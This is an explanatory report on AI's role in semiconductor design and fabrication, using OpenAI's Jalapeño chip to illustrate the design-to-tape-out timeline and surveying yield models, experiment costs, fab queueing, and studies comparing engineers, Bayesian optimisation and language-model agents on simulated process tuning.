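# AI and chip manufacturing: autonomous fabs, yield, and the limits on hardware self-improvement

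## How a chip is made and what a closed chip-making loop would be

A computer chip is a small piece of silicon that carries an electronic circuit. Companies make chips in factories called fabs, where machines build the circuits layer by layer on silicon discs over several months. Robots already carry the discs between machines, and software schedules much of the work. In an autonomous fab, software and robots would also make and carry out the decisions that engineers and technicians make now.

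The prospect matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems need chips. AI that helped engineers design better chips, or helped fabs produce more of them, would add to the computing power available for the next AI systems, which could then help improve chips or increase production again. How quickly this cycle could repeat depends on its steps, some of which need a person to judge or repair something and some of which simply take time.

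Jalapeño, a chip for running trained AI models, passes through all of these steps. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced it in June 2026 and developed it with the chip company Broadcom (OpenAI, 2026). TSMC of Taiwan, the largest manufacturer of advanced chips, makes it. OpenAI used its own models to speed up parts of the design, so AI contributed to the hardware on which AI runs.

### From specification to tape-out

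A design team starts from a specification of what the chip has to compute, how fast, and with how much power and silicon. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI put performance per watt first because its data centres are limited more by electricity than by money or floor space.

Engineers then divide the chip into blocks and describe each one in register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which specifies how data moves between the chip's storage elements at each clock tick. According to *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), a team typically writes only 20 to 30 percent of the RTL itself and licenses or reuses the rest. The larger job is verification, which means showing that the RTL does what it should in every situation the chip may meet. It can take up to 70 percent of a project's effort. Simulators feed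 the design millions of random but legal inputs, and proof software checks critical blocks exhaustively. Covering the last tenth of the test cases may take weeks of writing tests by hand.

After that the team freezes the RTL and starts the layout. Software translates the code into logic gates. Engineers and software then decide where to put the large blocks, such as memories, which is called macro placement. Other programs place the gates around these blocks and route the wires. The team repeats this process until every signal arrives on time and the layout meets its targets for power, performance and area. The last round of checks, called sign-off, compares the layout with the manufacturer's rules, which can fill more than 1,000 pages. The team then releases the finished layout to manufacturing, a step called tape-out.

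OpenAI says it went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. Its head of hardware, Richard Ho, says in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* that the norm used to be 18 months to two years. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months, from the first hires in mid-2024 to a tape-out in November 2025. The nine-month and 16-month figures are consistent if the nine months start with the first RTL, as Tom's Hardware describes it. Ho also says the AI-assisted work began in November 2025, but a nine-month design begun then would have ended in August 2026, and he says the first chips were coming online in May. A November tape-out fits the other dates better.

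Nobody designed the same chip without AI, so it is unknown how much of the saving came from the models. Ho gives much of the credit to experienced engineers. The team also avoided difficult features such as stacked dies and used the standard commercial tools for sign-off.

Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, distinguishes the time needed to produce a candidate design, to establish that it is acceptable, and to make the chip and observe it. An AI agent can write variants faster than simulators and engineers can check them, so faster design may only move the delay to checking. Wang also cites a 2024 industry survey in which only 14 percent of chip projects reported success with their first silicon. A tool vendor sponsored the survey and the results are self-reported, but they suggest that most designs have to be made at least twice.

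### From masks to a working part

Manufacturing begins with the masks, each of which carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. According to ASML's *Lithography principles*, a lithography machine shines light through the mask, shrinks the image and prints it onto the silicon, then shifts the silicon slightly and prints the next copy. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. A set of masks for an advanced chip costs tens of millions of dollars, which is one reason teams spend so long verifying the design.

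The silicon disc is called a wafer, and each copy of the chip on it is called a die. Wafers usually travel through the fab in lots of 25. TSMC makes Jalapeño's main die on N3P, one of its "3 nm" processes. Engineers call each generation of manufacturing process a node. Node names once gave the size of the smallest feature on the chip, but WikiChip's *Semiconductor fabrication process* describes the recent ones as marketing.

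Each layer goes through much the same cycle, the core of which Li (2023), in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, lists for ASML:

1. A machine deposits a thin film on the wafer.
2. Another coats the film with resist, a light-sensitive material.
3. A lithography machine prints the pattern into the resist.
4. An etching machine removes the film wherever the pattern has left it bare.
5. For some layers, a further machine shoots ions into the silicon to change how it conducts.

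Wafers are cleaned and measured between steps. Measuring them during production is called metrology. At every step the machine follows a recipe that specifies gas flow, power, temperature and time.

ASML's *How microchips are made* describes hundreds of steps and up to 100 layers, which must line up to within nanometres. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* gives about 5,000 steps for a modern fab. The two sources probably differ in what they count as a step, since every wash and every measurement can be one. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues, 2026) describes how wafers return to the same groups of machines again and again instead of moving down a line. Batches at quite different stages therefore compete for the same machines.

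Estimates of the total time vary. Wong and colleagues give three to four months for fabrication in one place and 8 to 12 weeks from tape-out to first silicon in another. Customers can pay for priority lots, which save several weeks. ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, says manufacturing takes from an average of 12 weeks to more than six months, and that assembly and test add four to eight weeks to the time in the fab. If Jalapeño taped out in November 2025 and the first chips came online in May 2026, masks, wafers and packaging together took about six months.

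After a wafer's last processing step, test equipment touches each die with fine probes to check it electrically. The share of dies that work is the yield, and a fab loses money until it is high enough. Machines then cut up the wafer and mount the good dies in packages. Packages for AI chips also hold stacks of fast memory. A final test runs thousands of stored test patterns on the packaged part. Samples, or every part for demanding uses, also go through burn-in, typically 72 to 168 hours of running hot, to expose chips that would fail early. Manufacturers can sometimes salvage a defective die by switching off the faulty core and selling the rest as a slower product, and OpenAI designed Jalapeño with that kind of redundancy.

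Designers often then revise the chip and send it back to the fab. By late August 2026, after about three months of work on real chips, OpenAI had a revised version in the fab, with roughly 25 percent more performance per watt. OpenAI plans its first deployment by the end of 2026, but Shan and colleagues expect volume production to grow gradually over 2027, with most of the output at the end of that year.

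Fabs are very expensive. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk’s AI Hardware Push* (2026) reports an estimate of $25 billion for Tesla's planned "2 nm" fab, which has a target of 100,000 to 200,000 wafer starts a month. That estimate looks low. TSMC spent $40.9 billion on plant and equipment in 2025 and planned to spend $52–56 billion in 2026, according to SemiWiki, while Tom's Hardware infers that TSMC's "2 nm" capacity would reach around 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. The comparison is rough because TSMC's budget also covers other nodes and packaging. The expense explains why chipmakers are slow to let people or programs experiment on production machines.

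### Three loops

"Closing the loop" with AI in chip making can mean three quite different things. Each involves a cycle of measuring a result, changing whatever produced it, and trying again. The loop is closed when no person has to act between one cycle and the next.

| Loop | What it measures | What it changes | One turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process control | Film thickness, line width and other properties of wafers in production | The recipe for the next run | Minutes to days |
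| Yield learning | Which dies fail, and why | The process or the chip's design | Weeks to months |
| Hardware feedback | What AI can do with the chips it has | The design and number of the next chips, and through them the next AI | Months to years |

The process-control loop is fast because wafers arrive often, and each arrival is a chance to correct the machine. In the fab models of *A Temporal Convolutional Network with Multi-Head Attention Model* (2026), wafers reach a given stage at intervals of minutes to several hours. Metrology limits the loop because measuring tools are slow and costly. *Graph Attention-Based Virtual Metrology for Film Deposition Processes in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026) notes that fabs often cannot measure every wafer or every step. Some corrections therefore rely on a sample or on a model's estimate of the missing measurements.

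How fast a fab learns to improve yield depends on how quickly whole lots finish. *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing* (2026) defines cycle time as the time from a lot's release to its completion, and lists slower yield learning among the drawbacks of longer cycle times.

Suppose residue builds up on the walls of an etching chamber, so the machine removes slightly less material per second than it did last week. Metrology detects that the trenches are a nanometre too shallow, and a control program lengthens the next etch by a fraction of a second, which returns the depth to its target. The process-control loop is closed because no engineer had to intervene. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC has automated something similar, using AI to analyse the condition of chambers in real time and choose when to clean them.

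Now suppose that dies still fail because the target depth is wrong. In the densest part of this circuit, a trench etched to the prescribed depth does not quite reach the wire beneath it. The controller holds the process precisely at that depth, so every measurement at the etching step looks normal. The fault appears only in the electrical test, weeks and hundreds of steps later, and any of those steps could have caused it. Engineers have to pick out failed dies, cut them open and trace the break back to the etch. They then have to choose between a deeper etch, which may damage the layer below, and a new layout, which needs a new mask. They test their choice by running more wafers. Software might take over all of these judgements, but the new wafers would still take weeks to make.

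Success there raises the yield of the existing chip, so the fab delivers more of those chips. But the hardware feedback loop is not complete until someone installs them, trains or runs AI on them, and gets from that AI a contribution to the next chip that the previous AI could not have made.

OpenAI describes this larger circle as a flywheel, in which better infrastructure makes better models possible and those models help to improve the infrastructure. Jalapeño suggests that one cycle takes about three and a half years, from the first hires in mid-2024 to the bulk of production in late 2027. The design phase, which AI helped to shorten, took nine months. Had it taken Ho's 18 to 24 months, the full cycle would have been 9 to 15 months longer. Even if AI accounts for all of the saving, it shortened the cycle by only about a fifth to a quarter. New generations can arrive more often than every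 three and a half years because the cycles overlap. OpenAI's second chip is close to tape-out and a third is in development. Ho doubts that the company will repeat the fast schedule back to back, because the underlying technologies will not have advanced enough to justify replacing a fleet of chips.

### The question for the evidence

The delay between one turn of a loop and the next can come from waiting for a person or from the time a physical process takes, and the two have different remedies. Better software can shorten the wait for an engineer's diagnosis. It does little to speed up a wafer that has thousands of steps ahead of it, unless it also leads to different machines or a different way of running them. Physical time depends partly on how a chipmaker chooses to run its fab. The Japanese chipmaker Rapidus wants to process wafers one at a time at every step instead of in batches,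 which its chief, Atsuyoshi Koike, expects to shorten the cycle but make the machines somewhat less efficient.

The mathematics of yield bears on this most directly, because it relates the number of defects to the number of working dies and shows how much a fab can learn from each batch of wafers. Experiments and benchmarks can compare AI with engineers or older software on the same task, but mostly in simulators or on small test designs. Working fabs show which decisions companies hand to machines, but those companies publish little and choose what they publish. Histories of particular fabs record how long it took to reach a profitable yield and what caused the delays, but they have no comparison fab to show what would have happened otherwise. Forecasts of how fast AI could improve its own hardware have to draw on all of these sources, and their reliability is limited by their assumptions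 about waiting times in chip-making.

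## The mathematics of yield and the time it takes to learn

A die can fail because a particle lands between two wires or a film comes out slightly too thin. Probability models calculate the expected yield from the rates of such faults. They also show how many wafers a fab must run to find out whether a process change has helped. Since each wafer takes months to make, that number limits how fast an engineer or a program can learn.

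### From defect density to yield

Leachman (2014), in *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, distinguishes line yield, the share of wafers that finish processing in the fab, from die yield, the share of dies that work on those wafers. Packaging and final test also cause losses, so *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for processors, multiplies four yields to get the overall yield of a single-die chip. Most of the mathematics concerns die yield.

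Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Dshkhunyan, in *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture*, start from a chip with n components, each of which fails independently with the same small probability p. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)^n. When n is very large and p very small, this is almost exactly e^(−np), where e is about 2.718. The product np is the average number of faults per die, which is also the die's area A multiplied by the defect density D. The yield is therefore

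Y = e^(−AD)

This is the Poisson model. It assumes that one fault kills a die and that defects land independently of each other.

At a defect density of 0.1 per square centimetre, a 1 cm² die has 0.1 defects on average, and about 90 percent of these dies work. An 8 cm² die, close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, has 0.8 defects on average, and only about 45 percent work. The same defect density therefore ruins a far larger share of large AI chips than of small phone chips.

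In practice defects cluster. B. T. Murphy of Bell Labs found in 1964 that the Poisson model was much too pessimistic for large chips. Ten defects that fall on one die kill one die, whereas ten scattered defects may kill ten. To allow for this, modellers let the average number of faults per die vary from place to place and average the Poisson yield over that variation. If the fault level follows a gamma distribution (a flexible, lopsided bell curve) with mean AD and shape α, the average works out at

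Y = (1 + AD/α)^(−α)

This is the negative binomial model, one of the most widely used, according to *Chiplet Actuary*. A small α means the defects are strongly clustered, and as α grows the formula approaches the Poisson model. Engineers can estimate α from the mean μ and variance σ² of the defect counts, as μ²/(σ² − μ). Bogdanov and colleagues give typical values between 0.3 and 7. With α = 2, the predicted yield of the 8 cm² die rises from 45 to 51 percent, while that of the 1 cm² die barely changes.

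The extra parameter, α, makes it harder to compare fabs, because anyone who infers a defect density from a yield figure alone has to guess it. A yield of 51 percent on an 8 cm² die corresponds to a defect density of 0.084 per cm² if there is no clustering, 0.10 if α is 2, and 0.12 if α is 1.

### Critical area and the kinds of loss

Some parts of a die are more vulnerable than others. Imagine two parallel wires 20 nanometres apart. A metal particle 16 nm across cannot bridge the gap wherever it falls. One that is 30 nm across can, but only if its centre lands in a strip 10 nm wide midway between the wires. Gupta and Papadopoulou, in *Yield Analysis and Optimization*, define the critical area A(r) for a defect of radius r as the area in which its centre must fall to cause a failure. The total critical area is the average over all defect sizes,

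A_c = ∫ A(r) D(r) dr

where D(r) is the probability density of the radius. Above the smallest size that inspection can resolve, D(r) typically falls with the cube of the radius. The critical area then takes the place of A in the yield formulas. If a designer widens the gap to 35 nm, both particles become harmless, and the yield rises although the fab is no cleaner.

All this concerns random defects. Systematic losses follow a pattern. For example, dies near the wafer's edge fail more often, or a particular arrangement of wires prints badly every time. Chips can also fail in two ways. In a catastrophic failure, the circuit does not work at all. In a parametric failure, it works but is too slow or uses too much power. Gupta and Papadopoulou point out that either type of defect can cause either type of failure. A lithography error that depends on the layout may stop one transistor from forming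 and only change the speed of another.

Leachman models die yield as the product of a random factor and a systematic factor. In one set of 755 wafers, the average yield was 43 percent. He used the best-performing position on the wafers to estimate that yield would have been about 52 percent with random defects alone, which leaves a systematic factor of 83 percent. He and Neil Berglund applied the method to 11 devices in a survey of five chipmakers in 2002 and 2003, and found that systematic losses exceeded random losses in eight. That count depends on their definition of systematic losses, which included sudden bursts of particles.

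Those processes are several generations old, but the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors' *Yield Enhancement* (2009) also reported that the most serious yield problem had changed from particles to designs that were hard to manufacture. This change favours automated diagnosis, because systematic losses leave signatures in time or on the wafer map that software can search for. To reduce the random baseline, a fab needs cleaner machines and processes.

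### How small losses multiply

Defect densities from different steps add up, so the yields of the steps multiply. If a process has 1,000 steps and a die survives each with a probability of 99.9 percent, only 37 percent of dies survive them all. At 99.99 percent per step, 90 percent survive. A modern fab uses 5,000 steps, according to Tom's Hardware, so a 90 percent yield requires that each step ruin no more than about one die in 47,000.

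If each of 1,000 steps has a 99.9 percent yield, perfecting one of them would raise the overall yield by less than 0.04 percentage points. Real losses are less evenly spread, and a few large problems usually cause most of them early in a process's life. Once engineers have fixed those, the remaining gains are small. Bohn (1995), in *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, reports from interviews with engineering managers that most improvements after the first year raised yield by 0.5 to 3 percent.

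### What an experiment costs in wafers

Small gains are expensive to detect. Suppose that a new etch recipe would raise yield from 60 to 62 percent, and that a fab makes some wafers with the old recipe and some with the new. The standard formula for the number of dies needed with each recipe is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two yields. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the gain if it is real. The result is about 9,300 dies per recipe. At 60 large dies per wafer that is some 155 wafers for each recipe, or more than 12 lots in all. Halving the gain to one percentage point roughly quadruples the number.

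Even this estimate is optimistic, because the formula treats every die as an independent trial. Dies on the same wafer go through the same machines at the same time, so they tend to fail together. In effect, Bogdanov and colleagues' variance formula for clustered faults multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)c, where m is the number of dies per wafer and c is the correlation between two dies on the same wafer. A correlation of only 0.05 makes this factor almost four, and the experiment then needs about 610 wafers per recipe.

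Fabs cannot run many experiments of that size. The usual trial splits one lot in half just before the step being tested, treats 12 wafers the old way and 12 the new way, and reunites them for the rest of the process. This removes differences between lots, but wafers within a lot still vary. Bohn measured that variation using wafer-by-wafer yields from five fabs, two of them at several stages of maturity. The typical spread within a lot was between 9 and 39 percent of the yield. He then simulated split-lot trials by repeatedly drawing wafers from these data, assuming that engineers adopt the new recipe if its half has the higher yield. Under that rule, a trial that gave no information would miss half of all real improvements.

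| True gain in yield (relative) | Chance of missing it, quietest fab | Chance of missing it, noisiest fab |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37.5% | 47% |
| 3% (such as 60% to 61.8%) | 18.5% | 40.5% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 22.5% |

The fabs would have needed roughly 40 to 630 lots for a 90 percent chance of detecting a 1 percent gain. One of the middling fabs would have had to devote seven weeks of a product's output to a single experiment. The data are more than 30 years old, and modern fabs may well be less noisy. But Bohn used ordinary production lots, and real experiments need special handling, which adds errors. One of his informants estimated that staff misprocessed up to a third of experimental lots.

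Ordinary production also supplies evidence, using almost no extra wafers. Machines drift a little and yields vary, and software can search large sets of records for a connection between the two. Bohn and Lapré, in *Accelerated Learning by Experimentation*, call this a natural experiment. It can have a huge sample, but it cannot show what would happen under settings the fab has never used, and two causes that vary together are hard to separate. Fab engineers therefore confirm a solution with a controlled experiment before they return the machine to production. Better data analysis can shorten the list of things they try.

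### Learning in series

Many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. For those, the learning time is the number of successive cycles multiplied by the length of a cycle. Suppose a cycle takes 12 weeks in the fab and three weeks of planning and diagnosis, and a process needs eight cycles to become profitable, for a total of 120 weeks. Software that did all the planning and diagnosis instantly would reduce the total to 96 weeks. Software that took as long as the engineers but made better guesses, so that five cycles were enough, would reduce it to 75. AI may therefore save more time by choosing the right experiments than by analysing results quickly.

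A fab cannot run all eight cycles at once, partly because large problems hide small ones. Leachman found that many losses had been present from the start of a process but became visible only after engineers had removed bigger ones. In his survey of companies at the "180 nm" node, it took 24 months from the first wafer start at any company for one of them to cut losses to 50 percent. Getting to 20 percent took 36 months. Losses at that node fell by an average of 6.5 percent a month, which halves them in about ten months. Gupta and Papadopoulou put the cycle time of the next node at more than six weeks, so at most seven full cycles would have fit in ten months.

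These rates can vary. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes yield improvement to deliberate work on yield and cost, whereas most earlier studies treated it as a by-product of volume. Bohn and Lapré found that one chipmaker had to produce anywhere from under 10 to more than 200 units, on a disguised scale, to raise yield by ten percentage points. They attribute the range to better systems for experiments, knowledge carried over from other products, and larger budgets. A twentyfold difference within one company suggests that chipmakers could learn much more from each wafer, although an AI system would not necessarily achieve this.

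### Why busy fabs are slow

A wafer spends much of its cycle time, the time from entering the fab to leaving it, waiting for a machine. Under Little's law, which holds for any queueing system in a steady state, the number of wafers in the fab equals the rate at which they enter multiplied by the average cycle time. A fab that starts 10,000 wafers a week and takes 12 weeks to finish them has 120,000 wafers in process. To cut the cycle time to eight weeks at the same output, it has to reduce that number to 80,000.

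Kingman's formula shows why that is difficult. For a single machine, the average wait is approximately

wait ≈ [u / (1 − u)] × [(c_a² + c_s²) / 2] × t

Here u is the share of time that the machine is busy, t is the average processing time, and c_a and c_s measure how irregular the arrivals and the processing times are (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The first factor grows without limit as u approaches 100 percent. For a step that takes one hour, the waits are:

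| Machine busy | Wait if the variability factor is 1 | Wait if it is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| 90% | 9 hours | 4.5 hours |
| 95% | 19 hours | 9.5 hours |
| 98% | 49 hours | 24.5 hours |

Fabs have plenty of variability because machines break down or stop for maintenance, and lots return to the same machines at irregular intervals. The formula is only a rough guide to a whole fab, where hundreds of queues feed each other, but it illustrates the owner's trade-off between speed and output. With a variability factor of 1, running the machine at 85 percent of capacity instead of 95 cuts the total waiting and processing time from 20 hours to less than seven. It also reduces output by about a tenth, and few owners want to leave such expensive machines idle.

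Better scheduling and more predictable maintenance reduce the variability factor, and AI could help with both. However, scheduling cannot reduce the time a wafer spends inside the machines.

### What fabs do to learn faster

The simplest remedy is to move an experimental lot to the front of every queue. Bohn and Lapré report that such "hot" lots take about half as long as normal ones, which implies that normal lots spend at least about half their time waiting. Hot lots make other lots wait longer, so fabs limit their number. A development project might get five normal lots and two hot ones a week. Even a hot lot generally takes more than a month to produce results.

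A short-loop experiment saves more time by running only part of the process. Bohn and Lapré give the example of a chip with 30 layers, at two days per layer, and a suspected fault in layer 10. If engineers split a lot that has already finished layer 9, they save 18 days, but completing the wafers takes another 42. If they can measure the effect right after layer 10, they get an answer within days. The result is also clearer because the 20 later layers have not added their own variation. To do this, engineers need to know what to measure and must assume that the change will not disrupt a later step. They test that assumption on the first full production lots.

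Special test structures let fabs measure failure rates of a few per billion. *A new paradigm for evaluating IC yield loss*, a Semiconductor Digest article by the developers of one such structure, describes wafers devoted to a single feature, such as the vertical connections between two metal layers. General-purpose test chips contain too few copies of any one feature to measure rates this low. At five failures per billion, a fab has to make 200 million connections to expect one failure.

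Parallel trials help when the questions are independent. A fab that suspects 16 machines can test them one after another, or test them all in one cycle with 16 times as many wafers. Bohn and Lapré estimate that one fab could have 50 experiments in progress at a time. Capacity limits the number of experiments, since every experimental wafer takes the place of one that the fab could sell. At the start of a new process all wafers may be experimental, but the share later falls to about 5 percent. An AI system with hundreds of good ideas would soon reach that limit. Parallel trials also cannot test the fix for a problem that another problem still hides.

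### Could simulation replace the wafers?

If a computer could predict the outcome of an experiment, most of these delays would disappear. Chipmakers already use lithography models to predict how a mask pattern will print, and programs known as TCAD (technology computer-aided design) to calculate how a process step shapes the silicon and how the resulting transistor behaves. At a trade conference covered in Semiconductor Engineering's *Powering Efficiency*, Joseph Ervin of the equipment maker Lam Research described a virtual fab that builds up the chip's structure step by step from the mask design and the process flow. Nvidia said that its software made TCAD 20 to 100 times faster, and Laura Matz of the materials company Merck KGaA gave an initial estimate that algorithms could halve the number of wafers needed to optimise a material.

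These are companies' claims about their own products, and none compares a predicted yield with the yield of finished wafers. Matz herself said that nobody can be sure a new material works until the fab has fully processed it. Using half as many wafers in each experiment also hardly changes the learning time if the fab still runs the same number of experiments in sequence.

The yield formulas suggest that simulation should work better for some factors than for others. Software can calculate critical area before the fab makes any wafers, because critical area depends on the layout and the range of defect sizes. The fab has to measure defect density, which depends on flaking chamber walls, worn parts and impure chemicals. Simulators can predict systematic losses if someone has already put the mechanism into the model.

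Some mechanisms that affect yield are unknown even to the people who run the process. All but one of the companies in Leachman's survey had started sending each wafer through the same lithography machine for all its critical layers because yields improved when they did, but they could not link the improvement to any specific kind of failure. Masks that all met their specifications also gave different yields, though a simulator built from those specifications would have treated them as identical.

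Precision is another difficulty. An average error of about three in 100,000 per step, always in the same direction, adds up over 1,000 steps to the difference between a yield of 60 percent and one of 62 percent. Engineers need much less precision when they only want to compare two recipes for one step, because errors in the other steps cancel out. Those errors no longer cancel if the change in recipe interacts with a later step, and such interactions are a main reason for running wafers through the whole process.

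Models that learn from data may also fail when a worn part or a new supplier shifts the process, even if they are accurate within the range of their training data. Banad and Sharif (2026) make this argument in *Physics-informed generative AI for semiconductor manufacturing* and propose building the physical equations into the model. They hold that even these models must be independently qualified before production. They argue these points rather than measure them, but their caution is more credible because they want more AI in fabs.

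Experience at the steel-wire maker Bekaert is another reason for caution about simulators, which, like laboratories, gain speed by leaving things out. Bohn and Lapré recount that results from Bekaert's central laboratory slowed learning in its factories on average, because the laboratory was too unlike full-scale production. Bekaert moved most of its experiments to a production line inside its home factory.

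A convincing test of a better model would use it to predict yield before the wafers enter the fab, for a process that was not used to fit it. The test would compare the predictions with the measured yield at each position on the wafer, and continue through a change of supplier or chamber part. The benchmarks that Banad and Sharif propose would count how many AI-generated designs and recipes pass an independent physics simulator. That would catch impossible designs and recipes, but it would not show whether the independent simulator matches the wafers. The most useful test would compare two similar yield ramps, one with the model and one without, by counting the full-length cycles each team needed to reach the same yield.

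## Experiments with AI in process development and fab scheduling

Researchers have mostly tested AI on tasks much smaller than a yield ramp, such as finding the recipe for one process step, choosing which lot a machine should process next, or explaining why a die failed. They often run these tests in a simulator, partly because real wafers are expensive and vary too much for a fair comparison.

### Engineers and algorithms in a simulated etch

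One such contest took place at the equipment maker Lam Research. For *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023), Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues built a game in which each player had to find a recipe for etching a deep, narrow hole in a film of silicon dioxide. The player chose 11 settings, including pressure, gas flows, power and wafer temperature. A simulator then returned a cross-section of the hole and six measurements, such as the etch rate, the width of the hole at the top and the amount of protective mask left. The recipe had to meet the targets for all six measurements at once.

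Each recipe cost the player $1,000 for the wafer and its measurement, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000 for operating the machine. Lam estimated both charges from actual costs. The player who reached the target at the lowest cost won. Players could not rely on luck, since only about one random recipe in 33,000 met the target.

Six process engineers with doctorates took part, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. They submitted an average of four recipes per batch and nearly always changed only one or two settings at a time. They improved quickly at first, then slowed down as they tried to get all six measurements right together. Senior engineers spent about half as much as junior ones for the same progress. The winner, a senior engineer, reached the target for $105,000, which paid for about 84 recipes at the average batch size.

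Kanarik and colleagues then gave the same task to three algorithms that use Bayesian optimisation, a common method for problems in which each trial is expensive. It has four steps:

1. The algorithm runs a few recipes spread across the allowed range.
2. It fits a cheap statistical model, called a surrogate, to the results. For every untried recipe x, the surrogate predicts how far the result will be from the target, μ(x), and how uncertain that prediction is, σ(x).
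3. A formula called the acquisition function ranks the untried recipes. One version picks the recipe with the lowest μ(x) − κσ(x), where κ sets how much the algorithm values uncertainty. Another picks the recipe with the largest expected improvement over the best result so far.
4. The algorithm runs the chosen recipe, adds the result to its data and returns to step 2.

Suppose the surrogate predicts that recipe A will miss the target by 10 nanometres, give or take 1, and that recipe B will miss it by 14, give or take 6. With κ = 2, A scores 8 and B scores 2, so the algorithm tries B. B will probably be worse than A, but it could be much better, and testing it will provide more information about a region where the algorithm has little data.

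The most successful of the three algorithms used a Gaussian process as its surrogate. This model assumes that similar recipes give similar results, so its predictions are more certain near recipes that have already been tested. Each algorithm ran 100 times, starting with 32 scattered recipes and then testing one at a time. The researchers set a cost limit of $105,000 per run, and only 13 of the 300 runs beat the engineer. They let one run continue past the limit, and it reached the target at $739,000.

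The algorithms did badly because they had no prior information about etching and too many possible recipes to search. Even if each of the 11 settings could only be high or low, there would be 2,048 combinations, and the algorithms began with 32 recipes. Those 32 cost at least $33,000, almost a third of what the engineer spent in total.

In the last part of the study, the winning engineer started the work and an algorithm finished it without further input from the engineer. The algorithm received the engineer's results up to one of five handover points, labelled A to E, along with narrower limits on the settings. The table shows the share of runs that reached the target for less than $105,000, including the cost of the engineer's trials.

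| Help from the engineer | Random guessing (estimate) | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 | Algorithm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Under 0.2% | Under 1% | 2% | 11% |
| Narrower limits, and results up to point A | 13% (limits only) | 20% | 43% | 42% |

The engineer's limits made a random recipe about 90 times more likely to succeed. Random guessing within those limits would have done about as well as the best algorithm without them. Much of the engineer's contribution was therefore to rule out most of the possible recipes.

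Even so, a handover at point A was more likely to raise the cost than to lower it. The best results came from handing over at point C, where the third algorithm brought the median total down to $52,000, half of what the engineer had spent alone. With later handovers the total rose again, because the engineer's attempts at fine-tuning cost money and gave the algorithm little useful data.

### How far the Lam result reaches

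The algorithms had some handicaps unrelated to intelligence. They ran one recipe per batch, so each recipe cost $2,000, compared with about $1,250 for the engineers. They also didn't use the cross-section images that the engineers could see. Such a partnership could therefore do better than halving the cost.

Other features of the study make the partnership look better than it should. The $105,000 benchmark comes from a single run by one person. Kanarik and colleagues found the best handover point by trying all five, but a fab would have to choose one in advance. The savings also depended on which engineer was paired with which algorithm. The game measured cost but not time, although running one recipe at a time could take longer than running four together.

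The simulator only needed to reproduce real etching results qualitatively. It modelled a single hole and left out chamber wear and differences between machines. Kanarik and colleagues list noise and drift among the factors that could shift the best handover point.

The game also supplied the target. In a real yield problem the target itself may be wrong, as in the earlier example of the trench that stopped short of its wire, and an algorithm that meets specifications more cheaply does not reveal that mistake. Lam's customers set the specifications for such work, so the study fits the company's business well, but it covers only a small part of what a fab's engineers have to learn.

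### Language models in the expert's place

Kanarik and colleagues expected human expertise to remain essential for the foreseeable future. They also suggested that algorithms with some built-in knowledge of the process could take over earlier. Later researchers have tried to supply that knowledge from old data and from language models.

In *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (2025), Gu, Ying and colleagues used earlier recipes and their results to train a neural network, the emulator, to imitate an etching machine. Yu Joe Lu of Lam worked on both this paper and the 2023 study. The team then trained a second network to work backwards from a desired result to a recipe, first using the emulator, which needs no wafers, and then refining the network against the machine model. They report that it found a plasma etching recipe in five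 iterations, significantly outperforming Bayesian optimisation and human experts. But the emulator relied on earlier data, whereas Lam's algorithms started with none. A fair comparison would include the cost of that data, unless the fab already had it for other reasons.

A language model can start without data from the process, because it has read about the physics. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, tested this at Argonne National Laboratory with two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5. The task was to tune atomic layer deposition, which builds a film by exposing the wafer to two gases in turn. Each gas reacts only until it has covered the surface, so beyond a certain point a longer dose adds nothing. The agent had to find the shortest pair of doses that gave almost full growth. In the simplest version of the simulated reactor, the growth per cycle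 was

G = G₀ × (1 − e^(−k₁t₁))(1 − e^(−k₂t₂)) / (1 − e^(−(k₁t₁ + k₂t₂)))

where t₁ and t₂ are the two dose times, k₁ and k₂ are the reaction speeds, and G₀ is full growth.

The agents worked on five simulated processes, with ten runs from each of two starting guesses. They reported success in all but one run, though their answers varied from run to run and depended heavily on the starting guess. On a process with two slow reactions, GPT-5 reported success in all 20 runs. When it started with doses of 0.2 seconds, it ran 18 trials on average and stopped at 86 percent of full growth. When it started with doses of 2 seconds, it needed eight trials and reached 99 percent.

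The near-perfect success rate therefore mostly measures the agents' confidence. Some good results were also easy to get. On the fastest process, the formula gives more than 99.9 percent of full growth at the 2-second starting guess, so the agent only had to confirm the answer and shorten the doses. Yanguas-Gil read the models' written reasoning and judged its logic sound, but found that the models' earlier choices could mislead them. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may be less quick to stop. The task had only two settings, compared with 11 in the Lam game.

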